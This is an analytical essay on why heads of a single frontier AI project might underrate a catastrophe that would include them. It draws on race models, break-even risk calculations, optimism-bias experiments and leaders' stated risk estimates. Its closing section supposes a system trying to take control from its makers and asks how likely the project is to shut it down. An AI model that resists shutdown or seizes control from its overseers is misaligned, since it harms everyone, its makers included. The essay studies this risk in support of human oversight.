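# Beliefs that lead AI leaders to discount a catastrophe that would include them

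## Why a sole developer is expected to weigh the whole risk

A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. Their goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do almost any intellectual work that people do, and then superintelligence, which would do that work far better than any person. Many researchers fear that humans could permanently lose control of such a system. In May 2023, the heads of these three companies signed a statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*). The worst case is a total catastrophe, in which AI kills or permanently disempowers everyone, including the people who built it.

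People who hold this view and build the systems anyway tend to give their competitors as the reason. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. It also cites Elon Musk as competing through his company xAI because he thinks the race would happen without him. The paper describes the developers as stuck in a collective action problem, in which all of them might prefer a halt but none gains by halting alone.

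On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human ability. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they argued for common standards partly by citing the competitive disadvantage of OpenAI's own pause in September, when it stopped training and testing its most capable models for safety work. OpenAI has an interest in rules that also bind its rivals, so its account is not neutral evidence of race pressure, but it does describe a pause the company actually made.

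### Proposals for a single project

If rivalry makes developers careless, one remedy is to have a sole developer, a frontier AI project with no competitor close enough to pressure it to move faster. The sole developer could be a company, a state, or a group of states. If several states own and govern it together, it is a joint project.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, gives a detailed plan modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental consortium that ran an early worldwide network of communications satellites. Nine countries would found the project: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, and four that matter to the supply of advanced chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Members would stop training frontier models outside the project. The United States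 would hold 52% of the votes and could pass ordinary decisions alone. Deploying a model, or releasing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained system), would require two thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders. Half of the data centres would be in the United States, and the leadership of every founding member would have access to a kill switch.

MacAskill mainly wants the project to have a monopoly, at least for a while, and to check any one country's power. A monopoly would give the project breathing space during the most dangerous stretch of development, and he thinks being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. He would accept a faster start in exchange for the power to stop later. He holds this view tentatively because the arrangement would be very unusual, a multinational bureaucracy might make bad decisions, and the project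 would concentrate a great deal of power.

Davidson and Hadshar reach the opposite conclusion in an essay on merging the Western AGI projects into one, though they call the question very unclear. They grant that a merger would reduce racing among Western companies, but doubt it would do so by much, since teams inside one project can race each other and regulation could restrain separate companies too. They worry more about China, which might respond to a merger by speeding up and trying harder to steal the model weights. And if beating China was the reason for merging, leaders could find it politically harder to slow down at the crucial moment, even with a bigger lead. Their best guess is that centralising would do net harm, mainly because it would concentrate power. They also put the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many in the field do, and a reader who puts it much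 higher could accept most of their reasoning and still want the merger.

A Western project with China close behind is not a sole developer in the sense used above. Governments have so far asked for less than either kind of project. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body, which would monitor others' projects without building anything itself. Altman and Brockman do not want a sole developer either. A People Matters report with the same title as the one in A News quotes them as preferring a field in which many companies succeed to a race with one "sole winner".

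### The argument in premises

The case for a sole developer is partly practical, since it would have more time and its model could be stolen from fewer places. The case also rests on a claim about motive, that a sole developer would weigh the whole risk.

1. No rival is close enough to force the project's pace.
2. A total catastrophe would reach the project's leaders along with everyone else.
3. The leaders believe this, and their estimate of the probability roughly follows the evidence.
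4. They count the catastrophe as a heavy loss to themselves.
5. So when the danger rises, they slow down or stop.

A factory owner who lives upstream loses nothing when the factory pollutes the river, so the state has to tax or fine the factory before the owner will take the damage seriously. Economists say that actors internalise a cost when they count it because they bear it. A total catastrophe would also harm the people who build the AI, so they should internalise the danger without any fine.

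*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes the corresponding point about states. People who want the United States to race for superintelligence assume that the technology would overpower the armed forces of any great power. If it is that strong, losing control of it threatens the state that built it as much as anyone else. The paper concludes that informed and rational states would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to.

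The argument that a sole developer would weigh the whole risk depends on whether a rival is near and whether a catastrophe would spare anybody. It also depends on what a handful of leaders believe about the danger and how much they would mind it. Roussel and colleagues remark that states decide based on the perceived cost of losing control rather than the real one, and the same must hold for individuals. A leader's perceived stake (what they believe they would lose in a catastrophe) can be much smaller than what they would in fact lose.

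### What one team alone would choose

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model the effect of rivalry in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has some capability c and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team that wins safely gets a payoff of 1. If another team wins safely, it gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, from 0 (it does not care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster). If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) point out in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that this assumes the disaster hurts all the teams equally.

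Suppose that nobody knows how capable anyone is, and that capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and some maximum μ. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, so it gains ε × se/μ. But it also runs an extra risk ε in the races it would have won anyway, and with n equal teams that means a loss of ε/n. Teams stop reducing safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1.

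With μ = 1 and full enmity, two teams settle at a safety level of s = 0.5 and five teams at s = 0.2. The chance of disaster is therefore 50% with two teams and 80% with five, even though every team gets nothing from a disaster. If the enmity between the two teams falls by half, they return to complete safety. If they remain full enemies but can see each other's capabilities, the average risk rises from 50% to 67%.

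A team with no rivals wins whatever safety level s it picks. Its expected payoff is s × 1 + (1 − s) × 0 = s, so it picks s = 1. The formula can't be used with n = 1 because it assumes that cutting safety improves a team's chance of winning.

A long lead has almost the same effect as being the sole developer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when capabilities are public, the front team's safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity between them. At full enmity, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.3, and so a 70% chance of disaster, while a lead of 1 is enough for complete safety. This is one way to quantify how close a rival must be to affect safety. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend that groups merge, except in some cases where each team knows only its own capability and extra teams make the winner safer.

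The lone team's choice of complete safety is weaker evidence of self-preservation than it seems, because the team would make the same choice even if it barely minded disaster. If a disaster has payoff d instead of 0, the team's expected payoff is d + s(1 − d), which is highest at s = 1 for any d below 1. A leader who rated ruin at 0.99, nearly as good as success, would also choose complete safety. In this model precautions only slow a team down, and a team with no competitors gains nothing from speed. Real leaders do have reasons to hurry, since they age while they wait and their funders may lose patience. When they weigh delay against safety, their choice depends on how likely they think the disaster is and how bad they think it would be for them.

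### How a shared disaster drops out of a race

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, racing teams take some account of disaster, but not enough. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) describes a race in which the size of the disaster doesn't matter at all.

Two players each decide when to deploy AGI. Let V be the value of a working AGI, I the cost of deploying it, π the probability that it is safe, and D the loss that each player suffers if it is not. The second mover's share of the prize is S, close to zero when the winner takes nearly everything. Then:

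- the first mover expects (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- the second mover expects SπV − (1 − π)D

Each player deploys as soon as moving first is at least as good as moving second. The term for ruin, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels, and the players deploy once V reaches I/((1 − 2S)π), a threshold that doesn't depend on D. A player who considered only whether deployment was worth the risk would wait until the first line was positive, which happens at the higher value of (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). Tan calls the gap between the two thresholds the "suicide region". Inside it, both players rush to deploy a system that leaves even the winner worse off on average.

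Suppose that I = 1, π = 0.8, S = 0 and D = 10. Racers deploy once V reaches 1.25, while a player who weighed the ruin would wait until it reached 3.75. If D rises to 100, the second threshold rises to 26.25, but the racers' threshold stays at 1.25. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range of V in which only the racers deploy, but it doesn't deter them.

If a player thinks it is more careful than its rival, D returns to the comparison as a reason to go first rather than a deterrent. It adds a bonus equal to D times the difference in safety. With D = 10 and a rival whose AGI would be safe with probability 0.7 instead of 0.8, the bonus is 1, which cancels the whole cost of deployment. The player would then deploy at any V above zero.

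The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that waiting does nothing to reduce the chance of ruin, because the rival will deploy anyway, and just as dangerously. Tan defends it as a description of a race already under way. In earlier work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which he discusses, the players choose before the race begins, and the prospect of a severe enough disaster can sustain cooperation. Tan also sees support for his model in the fact that the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 just as warnings about extinction grew louder. This is weak evidence, because leaders who thought the warnings exaggerated, or who did not much mind the prospect of extinction, would have sped up too. An observer can hardly tell these motives apart while a race is on.

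Later in the paper, the front-runner gains what amounts to a monopoly if reliable monitoring shows that its rival cannot deploy for a long time. It can then go back to weighing whether deployment is worth the risk, and with the numbers above it would wait for 3.75. D affects the decision again, but the value used is an estimate made by the people in charge of the front-runner.

### A rule for a leader without rivals

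Suppose that such a leader can either launch a superintelligent system or give it up for good. Three quantities describe what is at stake for this one person:

- L0 is the number of years the leader expects to live if nobody ever launches.
- L1 is the number of years the leader expects if the launch succeeds.
- C is what the catastrophe outcome is worth to the leader, in the same units.

If p is the probability of catastrophe as the leader believes it to be, launching is worth (1 − p) × L1 + p × C, and stopping is worth L0. Launching is the better bet when

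p < (L1 − L0) / (L1 − C).

The right-hand side is the leader's break-even risk, the highest probability of catastrophe at which that person would still rather proceed.

Suppose L0 = 40, L1 = 50 and C = 0. Forty years is roughly what an average person alive today has left, though a leader in their fifties should expect fewer. The extra ten years represent better medicine and whatever wealth and standing success would bring. A C of zero means that the leader dies and sees nothing good in the outcome. The break-even risk is then 10/50, or 20%. At that risk, the leader has an 80% chance of gaining ten years and a 20% chance of losing forty, so the expected gain and the expected loss are both eight years.

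The rule generalises Bostrom's calculation, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), of whether superintelligence would lengthen the lives of people who already exist. He also starts from 40 years of remaining life but sets life after success at 1,400 years, which gives a break-even risk of 97%. With a gain of only 20 years, the same arithmetic gives 33%. His general formula weights the years before and after by their quality and values catastrophe at zero. The rule adds the term C because some people do not value catastrophe at zero.

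The beliefs that might weaken a leader's caution each act on one of these quantities, apart from confidence, which can act on two.

| Term | Baseline | Belief that moves it |
|---|---|---|
| p, the believed probability of catastrophe | compared with 20% | Optimism about the odds, or confidence in one's own control, lowers it |
| L0, years without a launch | 40 | The conviction that ruin is coming anyway lowers it |
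| L1, years after a successful launch | 50 | Hope of a much longer life raises it |
| C, worth of the catastrophe outcome | 0 | Expecting to survive in person, or accepting replacement by AI, raises it |

A lower L0, a higher L1 or a higher C raises the break-even risk, so the leader knowingly accepts more danger. Optimism instead leaves the break-even risk at 20% and lowers the risk estimate that the leader compares with it. Someone who believes the risk is 10% when the evidence supports 40% will launch, but would have refused had they known. Better information could change that person's mind, but it would do little to sway a leader whose C has risen to equal L0, for whom catastrophe is no worse than stopping. The formula then gives a break-even risk of 100%, so that leader would launch at any estimated risk below that.

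The rule is crude because it counts only years of life. It values the fiftieth year as much as the first and leaves out children, reputation and conscience, all of which would make many people more cautious. Some leaders may also value permanent disempowerment without death above zero, and a bad enough version below zero. A joint project also has several leaders. Under MacAskill's plan, six of the nine founding members must consent to a deployment, so it can't happen at least until the sixth most willing founder is ready. That should stop one reckless government from forcing a launch, but it wouldn't guard against a belief that most of the governments share.

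### More risk than is good for everyone

The leader with the 20% break-even risk has no strange hopes and judges the odds correctly, yet the number is alarmingly high. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), by Katja Grace, explains why. Most of the harm from human extinction falls on people other than the one who decides, so a person who gambles with humanity for private gain will take more risk than is best for society.

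Grace describes someone who must either deploy the largest model yet or try to call off the project. This person thinks there is a 1% chance that the model is the dangerous one. They value the future of humanity a great deal, but less than ten times as much as their career, so to them the risk of deploying is equivalent to losing less than a tenth of a career. They would lose far more than that by calling off the project, so they deploy. Someone who valued the future at fifty careers would weigh the same risk as half a career, and would also deploy if stopping meant losing their whole career.

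Under the same decision rule, the leader and everyone else also have different break-even risks when the benefits are unequal. Suppose everyone has 40 years left to live, and success is worth ten extra years to the leader, counting money and status, but one extra year to everybody else. The leader's break-even risk is 20%, while everyone else's is 1/41, or about 2.4%. At a risk of 10%, the launch is a good bet for the leader and a bad one for nearly everyone else, although failure would kill them all. Splitting the benefits equally would close this gap among people now living, but it would do nothing for people not yet born, whom a person-affecting view leaves out because it counts only people who already exist.

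Tan reaches a similar result by a different argument. A planner who cares about both players counts the loss D twice, which raises the deployment threshold from 3.75 to 6.25 in the numerical example. So a front-runner that faces no race and fully weighs its own ruin still deploys too early. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, adds that most actors face a higher background risk than humanity as a whole. Any one person or government is less likely than the species to survive the coming years, so it has more to gain from a gamble that might remove the threat.

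Timing can widen the gap further. Grace notes that in many scenarios the catastrophe would come decades after the decisions that caused it. A leader who expects twenty good years first should set C at 20, which raises the break-even risk from 20% to 33% even if the leader has no hope of escaping the catastrophe.

The rule also treats the choice as "launch now or never", which Bostrom calls a simplification in his own first model, since a developer can often wait while safety work reduces the risk. A sole developer is in the best position to wait because it has no competitor close behind. A leader who believes the risk is 10% and would accept 20% has reason to launch rather than give up for good, but may have even better reason to spend a year reducing the risk first.

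## Underestimating the odds of catastrophe

A leader who very much wants to live can still take an enormous risk of dying along with everyone else if they think the risk is small. In the decision rule, their estimate of p is too low.

### What counts as optimism bias

Optimism bias is a systematic tendency to rate one's own prospects as better than the evidence warrants. A low estimate of danger doesn't by itself show this bias, because the estimate may be right. Bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years, according to *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Thousands of earlier bridges justify that confidence. There are no earlier superintelligences to learn from, so a low estimate for AI has to rest on arguments and on tests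 of weaker systems.

People can also be overconfident in their own judgement without being optimistic. A leader might insist that the risk of catastrophe is between 38% and 42% when the evidence allows anything from 10% to 70%. Their central estimate may be about right, but they will see little point in another year of safety research because they think there is almost nothing left to learn.

Motivated belief, which is believing something partly because you want it to be true, is a possible cause of optimism bias. The dissertation *The Evolution and Economic Consequences of Overconfidence* describes an experiment in which people revised their beliefs about how they ranked against others. They revised too favourably when they didn't expect to learn their true rank soon, and neutrally when they did. An AI leader's estimate of the odds of catastrophe resembles the first condition, because no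 one can check it before a launch.

### Comparing oneself with the average person

Neil Weinstein published the founding study, *Unrealistic Optimism about Future Life Events*, in 1980. He asked 258 college students how their chances of experiencing 42 events compared with their classmates'. The events included living past 80, owning a home, getting lung cancer and having a heart attack before 40. On average, the students thought good events were more likely to happen to them than to their classmates, and bad events less likely. A group's chances can't, on average, be better than the group's average, so Weinstein concluded that the students as a whole were too optimistic. In a second study, some students listed the factors that affected their own chances, and others read the lists. The readers became less optimistic but the bias remained, which suggests that it comes partly from forgetting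 that others have advantages too.

Harris and Hahn (2011) showed that unbiased people could give the same answers. *Unrealistic comparative optimism* (Harris, de Molière and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with imaginary people who know their own future perfectly. About 6% of people in the UK get lung cancer. On the usual scale, which runs from −3 (much less likely than average) to +3 (much more likely), the 6% who will get it circle +3, and the 94% who won't circle −1. The group's average is 0.06 × 3 − 0.94 × 1 = −0.76, which looks like optimism although every answer is correct. For the average to be zero, the 6% would have to circle almost +16, but the scale stops at +3.

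Two other artefacts bias results in the same direction. Small samples tend to include too few of the minority who will experience the event. People also tend to overestimate how common rare events are, so more people than they would expect have good personal reasons to think they are safer than average.

If these artefacts explain the results, people should look pessimistic about rare good events, since most people will miss out on them. Kruger and Burrus (2004) found this pattern in *Egocentrism and Focalism in Unrealistic Optimism (and Pessimism)*, where participants seemed optimistic about common good events and rare bad ones, and pessimistic about rare good events and common bad ones. Kruger and Burrus explained this psychologically, saying that people think about their own chances and neglect everybody else's. Either account leaves little room for a general tendency towards optimism.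 In five studies that controlled for the artefacts, Harris and colleagues found no optimism, and in two of them people overestimated the chance of severe outcomes compared with neutral ones.

Weinstein's method therefore provides weak evidence about AI leaders. Even without the artefacts, it would be a poor fit because it measures whether people think they are safer than average, and in a total catastrophe nobody is. In *Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism*, Shepperd, Klein and colleagues (2013) separate this comparative optimism from absolute optimism, in which a person's estimate is too favourable by an outside standard. They argue that the statistical criticisms mainly affect group-level comparisons. A leader who puts the risk of catastrophe at 15% when the evidence supports 40% makes the absolute error.

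### Learning less from bad news

*How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality* (Sharot, Korn and Dolan, 2011) reports the experiment that shaped the later debate. Nineteen people in a brain scanner estimated their chances of suffering 80 misfortunes, such as robbery or Alzheimer's disease. After each estimate, they saw the average probability for someone in similar circumstances, and later they estimated all 80 again. An average of 30% for cancer was good news to someone who had guessed 40% and bad news to someone who had guessed 10%.

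The participants moved their estimates further towards the average after good news than after bad news, and this was true of 15 of the 19. Sharot and colleagues also compared the size of each revision with the size of the original error. The slope was 0.72 for good news and 0.33 for bad news, so for the same size of error, people corrected their estimates about twice as much after good news. They remembered both kinds of number equally well, which means they had taken in the bad news but given it less weight.

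Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, objected that the method can produce this asymmetry by itself. One problem is that a person may rightly think their own risk is lower than other people's. Suppose someone puts their own chance of being robbed at 10% and other people's at 40%, and then learns that the true average is 30%. The experiment counts this as bad news because 30% is higher than 10%, but it is good news because the average is lower than the person thought. In the paper's simulations, unbiased reasoners seemed biased on the task. Shah and colleagues also ran five experiments and found no evidence of a general optimism bias. With positive events the asymmetry reversed, so that people seemed pessimistic.

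Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, replied that two earlier studies had sorted the news by people's beliefs about the average person and still found the bias. They also blamed the reversal on Shah and colleagues' choice of events. Some of the positive events, such as attending a friend's birthday party, were so likely that people could hardly raise their estimates. Most of the events were rare, which leaves more room to move down than up. When Garrett and Sharot simulated people who revised their estimates at random, the skewed set of events alone produced the reversal.

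They then ran a new study of 142 people, using everyday events whose average probabilities centred on 50%. For negative events, people changed their estimates by an average of 10.7 points after good news and 6.6 after bad news. For positive events the gap was much smaller, at 8.7 and 7.8 points. Marks and Baines (2017), in *Optimistic belief updating despite inclusion of positive life events*, tested 51 participants on a subset of Shah and colleagues' own events, evened out the size of the surprises, and also reported optimistic updating. Kuzmanovic and Rigoux, in *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating* (2017), compared people with a simulated unbiased reasoner and found the asymmetry only in the people.

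The next challenge used events that people have no reason to hope for or fear. Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism where there is none*, ran three preregistered experiments with a total of 300 people and still found what looked like biased updating, which hope can't explain. They also found that the results changed unpredictably with the sample and the statistical method. Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, tested 100 people on neutral events, such as buying laundry detergent in the next two weeks, and found no bias. They also reanalysed Burton and colleagues' data. In the pooled results of all four experiments, three of the four analyses they tabulated narrowly missed statistical significance, with p-values of 0.06 and 0.07, which doesn't show that the bias is absent. Garrett and Sharot had not preregistered their new experiment.

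Researchers still dispute the effect. People probably do give less weight to bad news about their own lives, because the effect has survived several corrections, but it is probably smaller than the original experiment implied. The participants were mostly students and online volunteers estimating their odds of familiar misfortunes, and none of them led an organization.

### A danger that everyone shares

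The laboratory task is mostly about personal risks, while a total catastrophe would happen to everyone at once, which may matter. In *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias*, Garrett and Sharot (2014) asked people to revise estimates of both their own risks and the population's. They found the asymmetry in both, but prior beliefs could account for it in the population estimates and not in the personal ones. If a leader thinks of AI catastrophe as a fact about the world, the experiments give little reason to expect a bias.

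Climate change is a closer comparison because it endangers everyone, though not equally. In *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change* (2025), participants judged the likelihood of 20 harmful consequences, read the scientific projection for each, and then judged again. Those with a stronger optimistic bias went on to do less for the environment. This suggests that bias about a shared danger can affect behaviour, though it doesn't settle whether the bias caused the difference.

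*Age Group Differences in Household Accident Risk Perceptions* lists the conditions that weaken comparative optimism, drawn from a review by Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd. People are less optimistic about events they can't control or have already experienced, and when they will get feedback soon. The head of an AI project has some control over the outcome, has never lived through an AI catastrophe, and won't get decisive feedback until it is too late. Optimism tends to be stronger in all three circumstances.

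Danger that people can see may reduce the bias. In *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating*, 58 people did the standard task outside the pandemic and 65 did it during. The first group showed the usual bias, but it faded in the second. A reviewer cautioned that the sample was small and the lack of additional measures made the result hard to interpret. If the finding holds, a frightening but survivable accident might correct a leader's estimate more than reports would.

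### Founders and chief executives

Founders seem to be more hopeful than the students in these experiments. *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988) surveyed 2,994 new business owners. Of these, 81% put their odds of success at seven in ten or better, and 33% put them at ten in ten. They rated the odds of other businesses like theirs considerably lower, and the poorly prepared were as hopeful as the well prepared. Some of these owners surely had good reason for confidence, but a third of new owners can't all have been certain to succeed. The owners answered after they had committed themselves, though, so their optimism may partly be a way of justifying that choice.

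Malmendier and Tate (2005), in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, studied when chief executives of large American firms cashed in their stock options. An executive's salary, reputation and shares already depend on one company, so a cautious person would cash in options fairly early to spread the risk. Some executives kept theirs long after that point, which Malmendier and Tate took as a sign that they overrated their company's future. These executives invested more when their firms had spare cash, and cut back when they would have had to raise money from outsiders, who they presumably thought undervalued the firm. On average, they did not beat the stock market by holding on, which is evidence against the obvious rival explanation that they had inside information.

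This evidence is closer to the case of an AI leader, because the executives put their personal wealth at risk and still seem to have misjudged the odds. But both studies concern the chance of commercial success. A founder can be sure that the company will thrive and still fear the technology, and some AI founders have said they do.

### How the least worried end up in charge

Leaders could underestimate the danger even if people in general judged it without bias. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, consider a group in which any one member can take an action that affects everybody. Each member estimates, with some error, whether the action would do good. If the action is harmful, most members will see that and hold back, but anyone who misjudges it badly enough will go ahead. A larger group is more likely to contain such a person.

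Suppose the evidence supports a 40% risk of catastrophe. People who could start an AI project estimate that risk, and their estimates follow a bell curve centered on 40% with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. Each person proceeds only if their estimate is below the baseline break-even risk of 20%, which is true of about one in 44. The chance that at least one person proceeds is 21% in a group of ten, 68% in a group of fifty and 90% in a group of a hundred. Anyone who proceeds has underestimated the risk by more than half, even though the estimates are right on average.

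Yudkowsky and Soares similarly say that some people in 2015 already thought making superintelligence safe might be as hard as launching a rocket, and that none of them founded OpenAI. Their *Making Sense of the Death Race* describes the heads of the leading companies as the kind of people who could convince themselves that building superintelligence would be fine. Yudkowsky and Soares campaign against building it, and some of what they report comes from private conversations that others can't check. Anthropic doesn't fit their account well, since its founders left OpenAI with safety among their stated concerns and then built frontier models of their own. Worry can lead people to start a company if they also think they would be more careful than the others.

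Having a sole developer would remove part of this problem. If a treaty or a government stops everyone else from building superintelligence, the other 99 people in the example no longer matter unless one of them gets the job. But someone still has to run the project, and the people with the experience to do it mostly come from companies that the least worried people founded and staffed. A candidate who thought the odds of catastrophe were 50% might refuse the post, and a government that wanted results might not offer it to them. Governments could correct for this by appointing someone who thinks the risk is high, or by giving a veto to a board whose members hold different estimates.

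### Denial that spreads through an organisation

Roland Bénabou's *Groupthink* (2013) offers a second explanation, which doesn't assume anyone has a fixed bias. In his model, people work on a joint project and care about both the final result and how they feel in the meantime. When bad news arrives, each person can accept it or explain it away. Someone who accepts it feels dread in proportion to the loss they expect.

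Suppose employees get true news that they will each lose 100 if the whole staff presses on with a project, and one employee's work accounts for 1% of the outcome. If the colleagues accept the news and stop, an employee who also accepts it has almost nothing to fear. If the colleagues all press on, an employee who accepts the news and stops still expects to lose 99, and has to live with knowing that. Explaining the news away is much more tempting in the second case, so denial spreads when it harms other people. When one person's overoptimism helps others, as when colleagues work too hard on a merely mediocre project, it makes the truth easier for the others to face, so they have less reason to deny it.

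A total catastrophe is an extreme case of harm to colleagues, so Bénabou's model implies that a shared fate makes an AI company's staff more inclined to ignore bad news. The argument for a sole developer depends on the opposite effect. But a leader who can stop the project has much to gain from accepting the news, since doing so could prevent the entire loss. In the model, beliefs in a hierarchy also pass down from the top, so a realistic leader makes a realistic staff more likely.

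This is an argument for a sole developer, whose head can prevent the danger by stopping and so has less motive to deny it. The head of one company among several is in much the same position as the employee, because their own decision to stop may hardly change the danger from the others. A joint project that no single government can halt would partly recreate the employee's position for each government. Nobody has tested the model inside AI companies, and it assumes that dread is strong enough to change what people believe.

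### What leaders say the odds are

Several heads and founders of AI companies have estimated the chance of catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as estimating a 10% to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. At an Axios event in September 2025, Amodei gave a 25% chance that things go really badly. In February 2025, Elon Musk put the chance of annihilation at about 20%. *Making Sense of the Death Race* quotes a much older estimate by Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, that the probability of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI was maybe 5%, maybe 50%.

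Two large exercises allow a comparison. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for subject experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests).

| Who | What they estimated | Estimate |
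|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2025 | things go really badly | 25% |
| Musk, 2025 | annihilation | about 20% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | extinction, or permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% (median) |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |

Amodei and Musk gave higher numbers than the typical researcher or forecaster. They are far too gloomy if the forecasters are right, and far too hopeful if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that superintelligence built today would almost certainly kill everyone. A gap between two groups' estimates can't show which group is biased, because bias is a departure from the evidence, and the evidence here doesn't establish a specific probability. The estimates also answer different questions, since a civilisation can go badly wrong without humans going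 extinct, and an estimate with no end date covers more than one that stops at 2100. Leaders also see unreleased systems and internal safety tests, which could justify a higher or lower figure than outsiders give.

Public statements may also differ from private beliefs. In a 2024 post for The Obsolete Newsletter, the journalist Garrison Lovely collected technology executives' statements about extinction. Altman said in June 2015 that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but in November 2023 he said he didn't think we were all going to go extinct. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta also builds frontier models, called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Lovely thinks Altman changed his tone because a growing company has to deal with investors, lawyers and regulators, though he allows that Altman may have changed his mind. An employee at one of the leading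 companies told Lovely that the founders' concern about extinction was usually genuine.

A leader's estimates over time are more informative than a single number because they can show whether the estimates rise after bad results as readily as they fall after good ones. Altman's statements are too few and too vague to check this. Leaders could make it possible to check by recording a probability for the same defined event every few months, along with the evidence behind any change.

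Leaders may also not act on the figure they state. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that some executives repeat the arguments for danger without really expecting to die, and point out that the executives' statements show no grief or alarm. This is a guess about other people's minds, and some people stay calm about dangers they believe in. If the guess is right, even a leader who states 25% could be acting on a much lower p in the decision rule.

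### What an underestimate does to the decision

A leader with a break-even risk of 20% who perceives half the true probability will accept any true risk below 40%. If they perceive a third of it, the limit is 60%. If they instead perceive half the true odds, the limit is about 33%, because a true risk of one in three has odds of 1 to 2, and half of that is 1 to 4, or a probability of 20%.

When the true risk is 40%, the first leader puts it at 20% and thinks launching and stopping are equally good, since launching would give them 0.8 × 50 = 40 expected years, the same as stopping. In fact, launching gives them 0.6 × 50 = 30 years, ten fewer than stopping. If success is worth one extra year to everyone else, launching gives them 0.6 × 41 = 24.6 years, about fifteen fewer than stopping.

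The slopes from Sharot and colleagues' experiment give a rough idea of how someone could come to perceive half the risk. Suppose a leader puts the risk at 10% and then reads a careful report that supports 40%. If they correct 33% of the error, as people did with bad news, they arrive at 19.9% and launch. If they correct 72%, as people did with good news, they arrive at 31.6% and refuse. A second report with the same conclusion would bring the biased leader to 26.5%, also enough to refuse. A sole developer that has time to wait for the second report is therefore safer than one that acts on the first.

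Real evidence is mixed, and repetition doesn't remove the bias when good and bad news keep alternating. If half the reports support a 20% risk and half support 60%, an even-handed leader's belief averages 40% over time. With slopes of 0.72 for good news and 0.33 for bad news, it averages about 33%. That is too low but still well above 20%, so on these numbers the bias measured in the laboratory would not usually be enough to make an ordinary person launch. The danger is greater with someone whose initial estimate is unusually low, and the way leaders reach the top makes such a person more likely to be in charge.

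## Expecting to stay in control or to survive

A leader can accept that superintelligence is extremely dangerous and still feel safe. They may expect their team to shut the system down before it does much harm, expect to hold enormous power after a successful launch, or expect to live through a disaster that kills most other people. A leader can hold any of these beliefs without the others. For example, someone with a well-stocked bunker may doubt that their team could shut the system down.

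In the decision rule, a leader who is confident of staying in control assigns a lower p, and a leader who expects to survive assigns a higher C. A leader who expects to gain power assigns a higher L1, the value of a successful launch, if the rule counts the enjoyment of power as extra years of life.

### Whether the project could stop the system

Suppose there is a 40% chance that a new system would try to take control from its makers. If it tries, the project notices and shuts it down with probability k, and the leader still has the 40 years they would have had without a launch. If the project fails, the leader dies. If the system behaves well, the leader gets 50 years. Launching then gives the leader an expected 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × k × 40 = 30 + 16k years, which is more than 40 only when k is above 62.5%.

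A leader who thinks k is 75% expects to get 42 years by launching, two more than by stopping, and so launches. If k is actually 25%, launching gives an expected 34 years, six fewer than stopping. Nobody has measured k for a superintelligence, because nobody has had to shut one down.

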